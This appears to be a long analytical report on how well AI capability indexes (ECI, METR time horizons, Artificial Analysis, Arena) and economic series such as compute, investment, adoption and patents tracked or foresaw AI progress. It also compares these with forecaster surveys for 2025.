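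Any claim that progress is accelerating depends on whether the scale's units are equal. Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI ability has equal units, as degrees Celsius do, so nobody can establish whether progress is exponential or slowing down. The formula does make the units equal by assumption, and a different formula could stretch one part of the scale and turn a straight line into a curve. But stretching wouldn't change the order of the models or the number of months one lab takes to match another, so a statement such as "the best open model is six months behind" is safer than "progress has doubled in speed".

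### Can last year's ECI score be compared with this year's?

A model's score from last year can be compared with a new one if both come from the same calculation. Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever it adds data, so an old model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* also describes a change in the method, which now gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Report writers should therefore download the full series again each year rather than add one new point to last year's chart.

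Flaws in the benchmarks also affect the index. Developers may report only their best results, so Epoch AI runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that the makers of open models tune them more to well-known benchmarks. If so, the index understates how far behind open models are. Ho and colleagues add that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any questions.

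A single index score doesn't show a model's particular strengths. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Even so, the index predicts most scores fairly well, accounting for 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

### How does METR measure a time horizon?

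METR sets its scale by human working time and doesn't need shared models to work out how hard a task is. It pays professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve for the chance of success. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the original formula:

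ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human in minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β is the rate at which success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p is one half, or 2^(α/β). For example, if α = 7 and β = 1, the horizon is 128 minutes, and the model would succeed at 73% of tasks half that long and 27% of tasks twice that long. Nguyen and Fithian treat this as item response theory, with human time as the measure of difficulty.

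The result is easier to understand than an ECI score, but also easier to misread. It describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI system can work unattended. It also doesn't mean that the system has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

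### Have METR's doubling times changed?

| Version | Tasks | Growth of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (March 2025) | 170, mostly 8 hours or less | Doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024 |
| 1.1 (January 2026) | 228, with more long ones | Doubled about every four months in recent years |
| November 2026 update | Adds much longer and more open-ended tasks | Still exponential for some abilities |

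The seven-month doubling time comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Doubling every seven months means growing 3.3-fold a year, and doubling every four months means growing 8-fold. The two figures differ mostly because they cover different periods, and Kwa and colleagues had already seen signs of the faster rate in 2025. An annual report that printed "seven months" in one edition and "four months" in the next would make a change of period look like a sudden acceleration. News outlets also confuse the two figures. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes the four-month rate to the original plot.

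The ECI and the time horizon both point to faster progress from 2024. The time horizon's doubling time fell from seven months to four, a 1.75-fold speed-up, which is close to the 1.95-fold speed-up that Ho and colleagues found with mostly different tests. When the ECI launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months. This second match is weaker evidence, because Epoch AI derived the conversion from models that appear in both datasets.

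Ho and colleagues also checked how well different measures predicted the time horizons of models they had left out of the fit. The combined index accounted for 85% of the variation and GPQA alone for 75%. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark behind the first takeaway of the 2026 AI Index, gave less accurate predictions than guessing the average. The comparison involves few models, but it is a good reason not to base a yearly chart on one coding test.

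### Why did METR run short of long tasks?

The models METR tests improved faster than METR could write and time new tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter of 2025–26, describes even the expanded version 1.1 of its task set as "now nearly saturated". METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the set had few very long tasks, and that METR had often estimated the human time for these instead of measuring it.

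The top of that interval is about 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, the interval covers more than a year of progress. Some of the error would affect all models alike and cancel out when they are compared, but an annual report still could hardly have measured one year's gain.

On May 8, 2026, METR added the last model in the series, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR had not published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it tells readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the best models.

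The update came on November 20. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also "getting harder to measure". METR added tasks that depend on judgement, and models did poorly on them. For example, it had models design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Such tasks need human graders, so they will be slower and more expensive to repeat every year.

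*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes extending the scale by predicting human working time from AI models' results, which would save METR from timing people on tasks that take weeks. But human time is useful as a scale because it doesn't depend on AI, and predicting it from AI results would give up part of that independence.

### How reliable is the time horizon within one version?

The growth rate is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Multiplying every model's time horizon by the same number moves the trend line up or down on a log scale without changing its slope. The slope could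 still be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, because those tasks would look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

Multiplying task length by the same factor also does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A yearly chart would make them look identical. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons grew exponentially, only that each doubling represents the same increase in difficulty.

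### Can composite indexes be compared across versions?

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on a changing set of tests, so scores from different versions are not comparable. GPT-5.2 at its highest setting scored 73 on version 3.0, according to Aigazine, and 51 on version 4.0, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis had replaced three saturated tests with harder ones in January 2026.

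An annual report that printed each year's best score would have made AI appear to be getting worse. The top score was 73 at the end of 2025. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, a score of 60 on version 4.1.

Artificial Analysis released nine versions of its test suite between January and November 2026. None of the nine tests in version 5.0.1 was in version 3.0, current a year earlier, in exactly the same form. Two are based on older tests. HLE-Diamond replaced Humanity's Last Exam, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 replaced an earlier set of tasks that models carry out on the command line.

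Even small revisions to a test can make its scores harder to compare over time. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that grade some answers, and scores rose slightly. Claude Opus 5 then led with 63, three points more than Fable 5 had scored in June, but some of that difference may have come from the change in graders.

The index can compare models from different years if Artificial Analysis scores them all on the same version. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) used it to describe which labs had led since late 2022. Current scores for old models are hard to get because developers withdraw many of those models. Raschka's online gallery of models keeps totals from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 separate, and some models have only the older total. Artificial Analysis could also link the versions through models scored on both, as Epoch AI does with benchmarks. Subtracting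 22 points would not be enough, because the new tests measure different skills and the gap between versions varies from model to model.

### Do Arena ratings mean the same thing from year to year?

Arena's formula resembles item response theory, with an opposing model in place of a question. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Models* covers both approaches. Two models that were never matched against each other can be compared through shared opponents, so ratings from different years are comparable when Arena calculates them together. Ratings copied from two annual reports may not be comparable. For example, the 2025 and 2026 editions of the AI Index use different versions of the ratings.

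The top rating rose by 98 points between February 2025 and March 2026, according to the 2026 edition. The newer leader would therefore win about 64% of votes against the older one (1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−98/400)) ≈ 0.64). This improvement is real but looks small beside progress on the hardest FrontierMath problems. Voters mostly ask questions that older models already answered well, and they cannot always tell whether a difficult answer is correct. When two answers look equally good, the vote is close to random, however different the models are. Human votes can therefore saturate too, and this is harder to notice because the ratings have no obvious ceiling.

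### Does a human baseline put tests on one scale?

Dividing AI scores by a human baseline lets different tests share a chart but doesn't put them on a common scale. Stanford HAI reports that scores on OSWorld rose from about 12% to 66.3%, which is a rise from 17% to 92% of the human baseline. Dividing both years' scores by the same number keeps them comparable, but the raw scores were already comparable and would have shown the same progress.

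Dividing an AI's score by a human baseline gives different results depending on whose score is the baseline. On MATH, the same AI score was 94% of an Olympiad gold medallist's but 211% of a doctoral student's. If Stanford HAI changed the baseline between editions, AI could appear to improve or decline even if its answers stayed the same. Division also doesn't solve saturation, because a model that scores 100% on OSWorld would be at 138% of the human baseline and could go no higher.

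### Which measure should an annual report use?

The ECI is the best choice for the main year-on-year chart. It covers many kinds of test, can still track progress when single benchmarks saturate, and can include most leading models. Annual reports should include its uncertainty ranges and the date it was calculated.

METR's time horizon would make a good second chart because readers understand hours better than index points. For 2026, version 1.1 supports a comparison only up to 16 hours. A report that wants to include newer models would have to use the November version for earlier years as well. The other measures are useful for narrower purposes:

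| Measure | How an annual report could use it | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Main chart, with every year taken from one calculation | Abilities that no benchmark tests, and each model's particular strengths |
| METR's time horizon | Second chart, with one version throughout | Most work outside software, and jobs without a clear test of success |
| Artificial Analysis index | Ranking of current models | Any trend that runs across a change of version |
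| Arena ratings | Chart of what users prefer, from one set of ratings | Errors that voters don't notice |
| Human baseline | A line on the chart of a single test | Differences between tests, and between the people who took them |

None of the five shows how much AI helps in ordinary jobs. METR's tasks come closest, but they are self-contained and have clear instructions, and METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks. METR's two-hour tasks are those that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours, rather than someone who already knows the project. To describe AI's effect on work, an annual report needs evidence from workplaces as well as test scores.

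## Which figures on compute, money, papers and adoption gave early warning?

Among the figures in annual reports other than test scores, training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model) gave the earliest warning of the AI boom. The best-known estimate of its growth was far too high, so readers could tell the direction of the trend but not its speed. Private investment and corporate adoption were worse guides. Both had stopped growing just before the boom, so a reader who extended either trend would have expected a few quiet years.

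This section tests each data series against two events: the boom in use and spending that began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the release in early 2025 of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that came close to the best American models. A series counts as early if extending its trend would have prepared a reader for one of these events, coincident if it moved at the same time, late if it moved or was published afterwards, and misleading if it pointed to a different outcome. The economist Susan Athey proposed a similar standard at an AI Index workshop, arguing that short-term measures are most useful when they predict long-term outcomes (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, *Measurement in AI Policy*, 2020).

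### Did training compute keep doubling every 3.4 months?

The 3.4-month figure comes from OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, usually cited as "AI and Compute". OpenAI estimated the training compute of well-known systems and found that it had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program, or roughly tenfold each year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2019 Report* repeated the figure as a highlight: "Post-2012, compute has been doubling every 3.4 months."

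Training compute had already stopped doubling every 3.4 months. AlphaGo Zero came out in October 2017, and GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, came out in May 2020. At the earlier rate, GPT-3 would have used about 550 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. It used 1.5 times as much, according to an analysis cited in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022).

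OpenAI's own figures showed the trend could not last long. OpenAI believed the largest training runs used hardware costing single-digit millions of dollars, and put the world's total hardware budget at $1 trillion a year. If the cost of a $5 million run grew tenfold each year, it would reach $1 trillion in a little over five years, around 2023. Cheaper chips would have delayed this by only a year or so. OpenAI wrote that cost would eventually limit growth, but thought the trend could continue for several more years.

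Sevilla and colleagues explain why the estimate was too high. OpenAI had data on only 15 systems and drew one line through all of them. Sevilla's team had data on 123 systems and saw two groups. The compute used to train ordinary models doubled every 5.7 months. From late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, large companies also trained a few much bigger models, whose compute doubled every 9.9 months. A single line that starts among the small models and ends among the big ones is steeper than either trend.

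The largest run that Epoch AI knew of when it summarised its findings was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The company xAI released the model in July 2025, so it can serve as a test of all three rates:

| Doubling time | Extended from | Expected by July 2025 | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months (OpenAI) | AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 4 × 10³¹ | About 70,000 times too high |
| 9.9 months (Sevilla and colleagues, largest models) | End of their trend line, early 2022 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | About 35 times too low |
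| 5.7 months (Sevilla and colleagues, ordinary models) | The same point | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | About 4 times too low |

The growth rate for ordinary models best predicted later growth in the largest ones. The 9.9-month doubling time for the largest models was based on only 16 models, and the team warned that the apparent slowdown might be noise. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* now puts growth for the leading language models at fivefold a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

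OpenAI also wrote in 2018 that more compute seemed to lead "predictably to better performance", at least in many existing fields. Anyone who believed this and expected even modest growth in compute, without knowing the exact rate, had four and a half years' notice of ChatGPT. But someone who checked the series again in 2020 would have seen almost no growth in three years and could reasonably have dismissed the warning as a false alarm.

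Parameter counts, which reports often print beside compute, were a worse guide. Earlier work cited by Sevilla and colleagues found that the number of parameters in language models had begun doubling every four to eight months. Even at the slower rate, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would have grown to more than 30 trillion by mid-2025. Stanford HAI gives 3 trillion for Grok 4 and says reported counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years. Developers found that more training data was often a better use of compute than more parameters, and several leading labs stopped publishing parameter counts.

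### Did chip sales give any warning?

Chip sales rose sharply at about the same time as the boom. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Extending the 2023 rate for two years would have predicted a 36-fold increase in the computing power sold per quarter, but the actual increase was about sixfold.

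The 2026 AI Index uses a different measure, the total capacity of all AI chips sold so far, and reports that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In Stanford HAI's own quarterly totals, annual growth slowed from 5.6-fold in 2023 to 4.4-fold in 2024 and 3.3-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Part of the early growth may be an artefact, because data for some chip designers begin only in 2024. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives growth of 2.6-fold for the most recent year, so a forecast that extended the 3.3-fold rate would already have been too high.

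These three growth rates are easy to confuse. Fivefold is the growth in compute for one leading model, 2.5-fold is the growth in new chips sold each quarter, and 3.3-fold is the growth in the total stock of chips. If a developer uses a larger share of the world's chips or trains for longer, its model's compute can grow faster than the stock, but only for a while.

Air Street Capital's State of AI Compute Index tracks AI chip deployments and the use of chips in research. It can't be rated as a warning signal because it has no forecast or headline growth rate to test. Data on chips in published research also tend to trail sales, because research takes time to publish and the companies that buy the most chips often don't name the ones they use. By the end of 2025, Stanford HAI could identify 28 notable models trained on NVIDIA's H100, the chip that led the 2023 surge, but 84 trained on its predecessor,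 the A100.

### Did the fall in investment mislead readers?

The fall in private AI investment misled readers who treated the latest change as a trend. Stanford HAI's *2023 AI Index Report* (2023), published five months after ChatGPT's release, reported that private investment had dropped by 26.7% in 2022, to $91.9 billion, the first fall in a decade. Stanford HAI reported a second fall a year later, but by 2025 private investment had reached $344.7 billion.

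The same reports also contained data for a much better forecast. The 2023 edition noted that investment was still 18 times its 2013 level, which means it had grown about 38% a year. In 2019 the AI Index had reported that investment in start-ups alone grew more than 48% a year from 2010 to reach $37.4 billion, according to MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *2019 AI Report Tracks Profound Growth*.

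| Line extended | Expected for 2025 |
|---|---|
| The fall in 2022 (26.7% a year) | $36 billion |
| No change from 2022 | $92 billion |
| Growth from 2013 to 2022 (38% a year) | $241 billion |
| Growth from 2010 to 2019 (48% a year) | $393 billion |
| What came | $345 billion |

The match with the last line is partly luck, because the 2019 series covered a different set of deals and 2025 was exceptional. For 2023, the same line would have given about $179 billion, but the actual figure was $104 billion. Still, both long trends were far closer to the outcome than the fall reported in the headline.

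Stanford HAI did not know why AI investment had fallen. Ray Perrault, who co-directed the AI Index, told IEEE Spectrum that investment in start-ups had dropped across the board in 2022, and that the team had not been able to find out whether AI had done better or worse than the rest. Readers needed that comparison, because a drop in line with other start-ups would reflect interest rates more than anything specific to AI.

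Funding for generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, gave a useful signal. The 2024 edition, published that April, reported that this funding had grown almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, while total AI funding was still falling. Generative AI funding reached $170.9 billion in 2025. The report came too late to warn of ChatGPT but well before most of that money arrived.

Stanford HAI also revises old figures, so combining numbers from different editions is risky. Computing's *AI investment falls for first time in a decade* gives the 2021 total as $125.4 billion, the figure used in the original comparison with 2022. The 2026 edition gives $145.4 billion for 2021 and $113.0 billion for 2022, which reduces the fall from 27% to 22%. Comparing the old 2021 figure with the new 2022 one would give a fall of only 10%. Confusing one type of total with another can cause a larger error. IEEE Spectrum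 reported that private investment had fallen to $189.6 billion, twice Stanford HAI's figure, apparently because it used the broader total that includes mergers and share offerings.

Even a correct total may be a poor measure of how widely investors are betting on AI, because OpenAI's $40 billion funding round alone made up about 12% of the 2025 total for private investment. The series also leaves out most state money. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, more than the $131.8 billion of private investment it counts for China from 2013 to 2025.

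### When did revenue show the boom?

Revenue figures confirmed the boom but came too late to predict it. None of the main takeaways in the 2023 AI Index concerned AI developers' revenue. The 2026 edition charts this revenue, but the estimates start only around ChatGPT's release. The lack of earlier figures is partly unavoidable, because the leading companies had little to sell before then.

Revenue has grown very fast since then. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's 2024 revenue at around $3.7 billion. By early 2026, according to Stanford HAI, OpenAI was earning at a rate of $25 billion a year, nearly seven times its 2024 revenue, and Anthropic at a rate of $19 billion. Stanford HAI calls such figures directional because they come from company statements and press reports, and the accounting varies.

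Revenue arrived late, but it is better evidence of demand than investment is, because customers are paying for something they use now rather than something they expect. AI Digest also asked its forecasters to predict revenue, so it is one of the few economic series with forecasts to check.

### Why did corporate adoption jump from 55% to 88%?

The AI Index takes its adoption figure from a yearly McKinsey survey, which asks people whether their organisations use AI. The Index's 2023 edition said that adoption had more than doubled since 2017 but had "plateaued in recent years between 50% and 60%". The survey figure was still in that range in 2023, at 55%, but rose to 78% in 2024 and 88% in 2025.

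The early doubling and the later jump are both imperfect measures of change. In 2017 McKinsey counted organisations that used AI in a core part of the business or at scale. In 2018 and 2019 it counted those that had built at least one AI capability into their processes or products. Since 2020 it has counted those that have adopted AI in at least one business function. The first definition was much stricter than the later ones, so some of the growth after 2017 came from the change in definition.

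The survey question stayed similar through the jump after 2023, but what counted as using AI had changed. Before ChatGPT, a company usually had to build or buy a specialised system. Now a company may answer "yes" because its marketing department drafts text with a chatbot. The plateau therefore fairly described the use of an older, more expensive kind of AI, but it gave no warning that a cheaper kind was about to arrive.

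"At least one function" is also a low bar. In the same 2025 survey, for nearly every business function, fewer than 10% of respondents said their organisations were using AI agents at scale. The main series is at 88%, so like an old benchmark it is nearly saturated and can rise by only 12 more points, however much more companies use AI.

The choice of sample matters just as much. The 2026 edition reports several adoption figures that readers could easily mistake for one another:

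| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 88% | Survey respondents whose organisations use AI in at least one function |
| 79% | Respondents whose organisations regularly use generative AI in at least one function |
| 53% | Americans aged 18 to 64 who say they use generative AI |
| 28.3% | People in the United States who use AI, as estimated from Microsoft's usage data |

The last two figures appear in the same takeaway, where Stanford HAI writes that generative AI "reached 53% population adoption within three years" and then that the United States ranks 24th at 28.3%. Both figures describe the United States, and they differ because one comes from asking people and the other from tracking software use. A reader would naturally take the first as a world figure and conclude that Americans are far behind. The edition also gives generative AI adoption by organisations as 70% in its highlights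 and 79% in the text and chart.

The share of American job postings that listed AI skills ended up close to its earlier trend but did not follow it steadily. It rose from 1.7% in 2021 to 1.9% in 2022. At that rate it would have reached 2.5% in 2025, and the actual figure was 2.6%. But the 2024 edition reported a fall to 1.6% in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT came out. A reader who extended that fall would have expected demand for AI skills to shrink just as the boom began. The share is also a weak measure of AI use, because most people who use a chatbot at work don't need AI in their job description.

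### Did papers and patents foreshadow China's rise?

China led in papers and patents several years before its models came close to the best American ones. The 2021 AI Index reported that China had overtaken the United States in citations of AI journal articles, some years after passing it in the number of articles. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model close to the best American ones, came out about four years later. The change in patents was even larger. The American share of AI patents granted worldwide fell from a peak of 42.8% in 2015 to 12.1% in 2024, while China's rose from under 20% to 74.2%.

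If papers and patents predict strong models, though, they should do so for other countries as well, and mostly they don't:

| | Share of AI papers, 2024 | Share of AI patents, 2024 | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 17.8% | 74.2% | 35 |
| Europe | 11.1% | 3.0% | 2 |
| India | 7.6% | 0.4% | None on the chart |
| United States | 7.3% | 12.1% | 59 |

Europe published more papers than the United States and received more citations, 19.5% of the world total against 12.6%, so anyone using papers to predict strong models would have expected a lot from Europe. The paper shares are rough, because Stanford HAI could not assign 39% of the papers to any country. Patents per person were no better as a predictor. South Korea ranked first in patents per person and third in notable models, but Luxembourg ranked second in patents per person and Japan fifth, and neither appears on Stanford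 HAI's chart of countries with notable models.

China had other advantages that these series don't measure, such as large technology companies and a big domestic market, which may explain both its papers and its models. Its patents also had less influence than would be expected from their number. American patents received 52% of all citations from later AI patents, and Chinese patents received 30%.

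A better indicator is the list of the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year. In 2021 American institutions contributed to 64 of them and Chinese institutions to 33. The gap then narrowed from 31 papers to 24 in 2022, 16 in 2023 and 5 in 2024. Extending the trend of the first three years would have given a gap of about 8 or 9 for 2024, so it was steady enough to use. But papers need time to collect citations, and the 2024 figures came out in April 2026, more than a year too late to warn readers of R1.

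Papers are also becoming a weaker guide to the leading models, because the companies with the best models publish less about how they made them. In 2021, 17 of the top 100 papers came from companies alone, and in 2024 six did. Meanwhile, companies came to dominate model development, producing 93 of the 102 notable models of 2025.

Counts of notable models are hard to compare across editions. The 2023 edition counted 32 significant models from industry and three from universities in 2022, but the database behind the 2026 edition contains 91 notable models for 2022. Epoch AI, which maintains the database, keeps adding older models, so differences between editions partly reflect the database's growth. The criteria may also have changed. Even the direction of the latest change is unclear. Stanford HAI writes that fewer notable models came out in 2025 than in 2024, but its chart of how developers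 released them, which may not include every model, shows 102 for 2025 and 98 for 2024.

The count also treats a small improvement and a major advance as equal. Epoch AI avoids part of this problem by counting only models above a certain amount of training compute. Grok 3 was the first to pass 10²⁶ operations, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected that around 30 models would have done so by the start of 2027. This is one of the few forecasts based on such a series that give both a number and a date. It will be difficult to grade because many developers don't disclose their models' compute, so Epoch AI has to estimate it.

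### Are falling prices a useful signal?

The price of using AI at a given level of ability fell sharply, but reports published the figure after the boom had begun. The 2025 AI Index reported that using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, a drop of more than 280-fold. This helps to explain why companies could offer AI so widely, but the price fell while adoption was already rising.

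Better chips explain very little of the 280-fold drop in the price of AI. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which would roughly halve prices over two years. Most of that gain came after mid-2024. The rest of the drop must have come from smaller and more efficient models, better software and lower profit margins. A forecast of AI prices based on chip prices would have been wrong by a factor of more than 100.

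Extending the 280-fold fall in price would have been a mistake too. Another two years at that pace would bring the price to about a fortieth of a cent per million tokens, but by then few customers would want a model from 2022 even at that price. The measure also depends on the benchmark used to define ability, in this case MMLU, which leading models have since saturated. And a lower price per token doesn't necessarily mean a lower price per task, because reasoning models can use many more tokens to answer the same question.

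The cost of training the best models is growing 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. This fits the figures for compute and its price. If compute grows fivefold a year and a dollar buys 49% more of it each year, costs should grow about 3.4-fold. Few series in annual reports can be checked against each other this well.

### How does each series rate?

The ratings below are based on a single period, with one boom and one country that caught up. With this many series, one or two could look like early warnings by chance, and a series that misled readers in 2023 might work well next time. Training compute has the strongest case for being more than luck, because OpenAI gave a reason in advance why it should matter.

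| Series | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Early | Pointed to larger and better models four and a half years before ChatGPT, but the published rate was far too high |
| Parameter counts | Misleading | Growth slowed and labs stopped reporting the number while compute kept rising |
| AI chip sales and capacity | Coincident | Surged in 2023, then grew more slowly |
| Total private investment | Misleading | Fell in 2022 and 2023, just before a record rise, although the long-run trend was a fair guide |
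| Investment in generative AI | Coincident | Rose in 2023 with the boom, but gave a year's notice of the much larger sums in 2025 |
| Revenue of AI companies | Late | Reports began to track it after the boom had started |
| Corporate adoption | Misleading | Levelled off before the boom, and its meaning changed with the question and the technology |
| Job postings for AI skills | Misleading | Fell in 2023, the first full year of the boom |
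| Number of papers and patents | Early for China, misleading elsewhere | China led about four years before R1, but Europe's many papers did not bring many leading models |
| Most-cited papers | Late | Showed China closing the gap, but the figures take more than a year to come out |
| Counts of notable models | Misleading | Old counts change greatly between editions, and all models count equally |
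| Price of a fixed level of ability | Coincident | Fell while use was spreading |
| State of AI Compute Index | Not rated | Has no forecast or headline growth rate to test |

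## Did surveyed forecasters and dated scenarios do better than the reports?

Surveyed forecasters predicted AI test scores for 2025 better than the annual reports did, but they were far off on revenue and public concern. The most direct comparison is on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems. By late January 2025, the median respondent to AI Digest's survey had forecast that AI would solve 40% of them by the end of the year, and the result was 40.7%. In April, Stanford HAI wrote that AI solved only 2%. Most other groups of forecasters, before and since, expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

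The State of AI Report's 48% hit rate can't be compared directly with these forecasts, which are medians. An outcome should be equally likely to fall above or below a median forecast, so an ideal forecaster would score about half if each forecast were read as "at least this much". The survey would score five out of seven on that reading, because five of its seven numerical outcomes exceeded the median forecast. A better test is whether the forecasts came closer to the outcomes than a simple rule, such as assuming that nothing would change.

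### How close did the AI Digest survey come?

AI Digest asked its 421 respondents about five benchmarks, OpenAI's risk ratings, revenue and public concern. The medians and outcomes below come from Epoch AI. The starting values include the results of o3, a model OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Error | Error if nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
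| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points | 9.2 points |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points | 47 points |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points | 48.1 points |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points | 16.7 points |
| Annualized revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | $14.4 billion | $25.7 billion |
| Public concern | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 1.4 points | 0.2 points |

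Cybench is a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions. Annualized revenue is one month's combined revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, multiplied by twelve. Public concern is the share of Americans who named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem.

The median forecast beat the assumption of no change on six of the seven questions, though only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified. On the seventh, public concern, its error was about eight times that of assuming no change.

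The FrontierMath forecast is a little less impressive than its small error suggests. o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24%, and according to the AI Futures Project, 275 of the 413 forecasters on the leaderboard answered after o3 was announced. These two thirds only had to predict the rise from 24%. The RE-Bench result is uncertain because it comes from a single model, Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher.

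The forecasters' largest benchmark error was on Cybench. Epoch AI suggests two causes, based on a few dozen respondents' explanations of their forecasts. Some respondents cited the test's difficulty instead of extrapolating from past scores. Others expected AI companies to withhold high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

The forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. They reasoned that companies were training their models hard for this test and that scores tend to rise quickly once they leave the bottom of the scale. Epoch AI considers both arguments sound and isn't sure why they failed. It had run many models on the test, and 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of them. The median forecast of 88% therefore implied that a single model would solve about as many problems as all of those models combined.

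Among OpenAI's risk ratings, respondents clearly misjudged the one for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which the median respondent gave only a 30% chance of rising. Under OpenAI's rules, the rating would rise if a model could either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or give meaningful help to a person with basic training. Many respondents argued that truly new threats would be difficult for a model, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But respondents also expected models to give non-experts little meaningful help, which Epoch AI considers wrong because GPT-5.2 seems to give such help.

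### Why did forecasts of test scores do better?

Epoch AI attributes this to forecasters having better data on benchmarks than on AI's effects in the world. Benchmarks usually have a history of scores from which forecasters can extrapolate. Public concern had no comparable trend, and some respondents expected it to jump because of job losses and fears about safety.

The survey made the revenue forecast worse by giving a starting value that was too low. The $4.7 billion figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by December OpenAI and Anthropic together were already at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting value would have given $19.2 billion, more than $11 billion too low. Epoch AI also considered whether respondents had confused annualized revenue with the year's total.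 Of the 33 explanations it could read, nine clearly used the annualized figure and two used the total, so confusion was probably not the main cause of the error.

The contrast between benchmarks and revenue arises partly because test scores can't exceed 100%, while revenue has no upper limit. A forecaster who starts from a score of 71.7% can't be too low by more than about 28 points. Measured on a logarithmic scale from the correct starting value, the median forecast predicted 59% of the growth in revenue (ln(16 ÷ 6.4) ÷ ln(30.4 ÷ 6.4)). It predicted 57% of the gain in points on Cybench, the benchmark with the least accurate forecast. By this measure, revenue was no harder to predict than Cybench.

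By contrast, the forecasters badly misjudged how much public concern would change. The poll question was also a poor measure of concern about AI. Each person names the most important problem, so someone can worry a good deal about AI and still answer "the economy". The AI Futures Project, which used a similar measure for its own forecasts, later wondered whether it should have chosen a better one.

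The evidence that benchmarks are easier to forecast is thin, because only two questions covered money and opinion and only three covered risk ratings. It does fit the State of AI Report's record, in which predictions about investment did worse than those about research.

### Are there any results for 2026?

AI Digest's second survey closed on January 25, 2026. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much faster people work with AI ("uplift"). Most of its questions can't be settled until the year ends.

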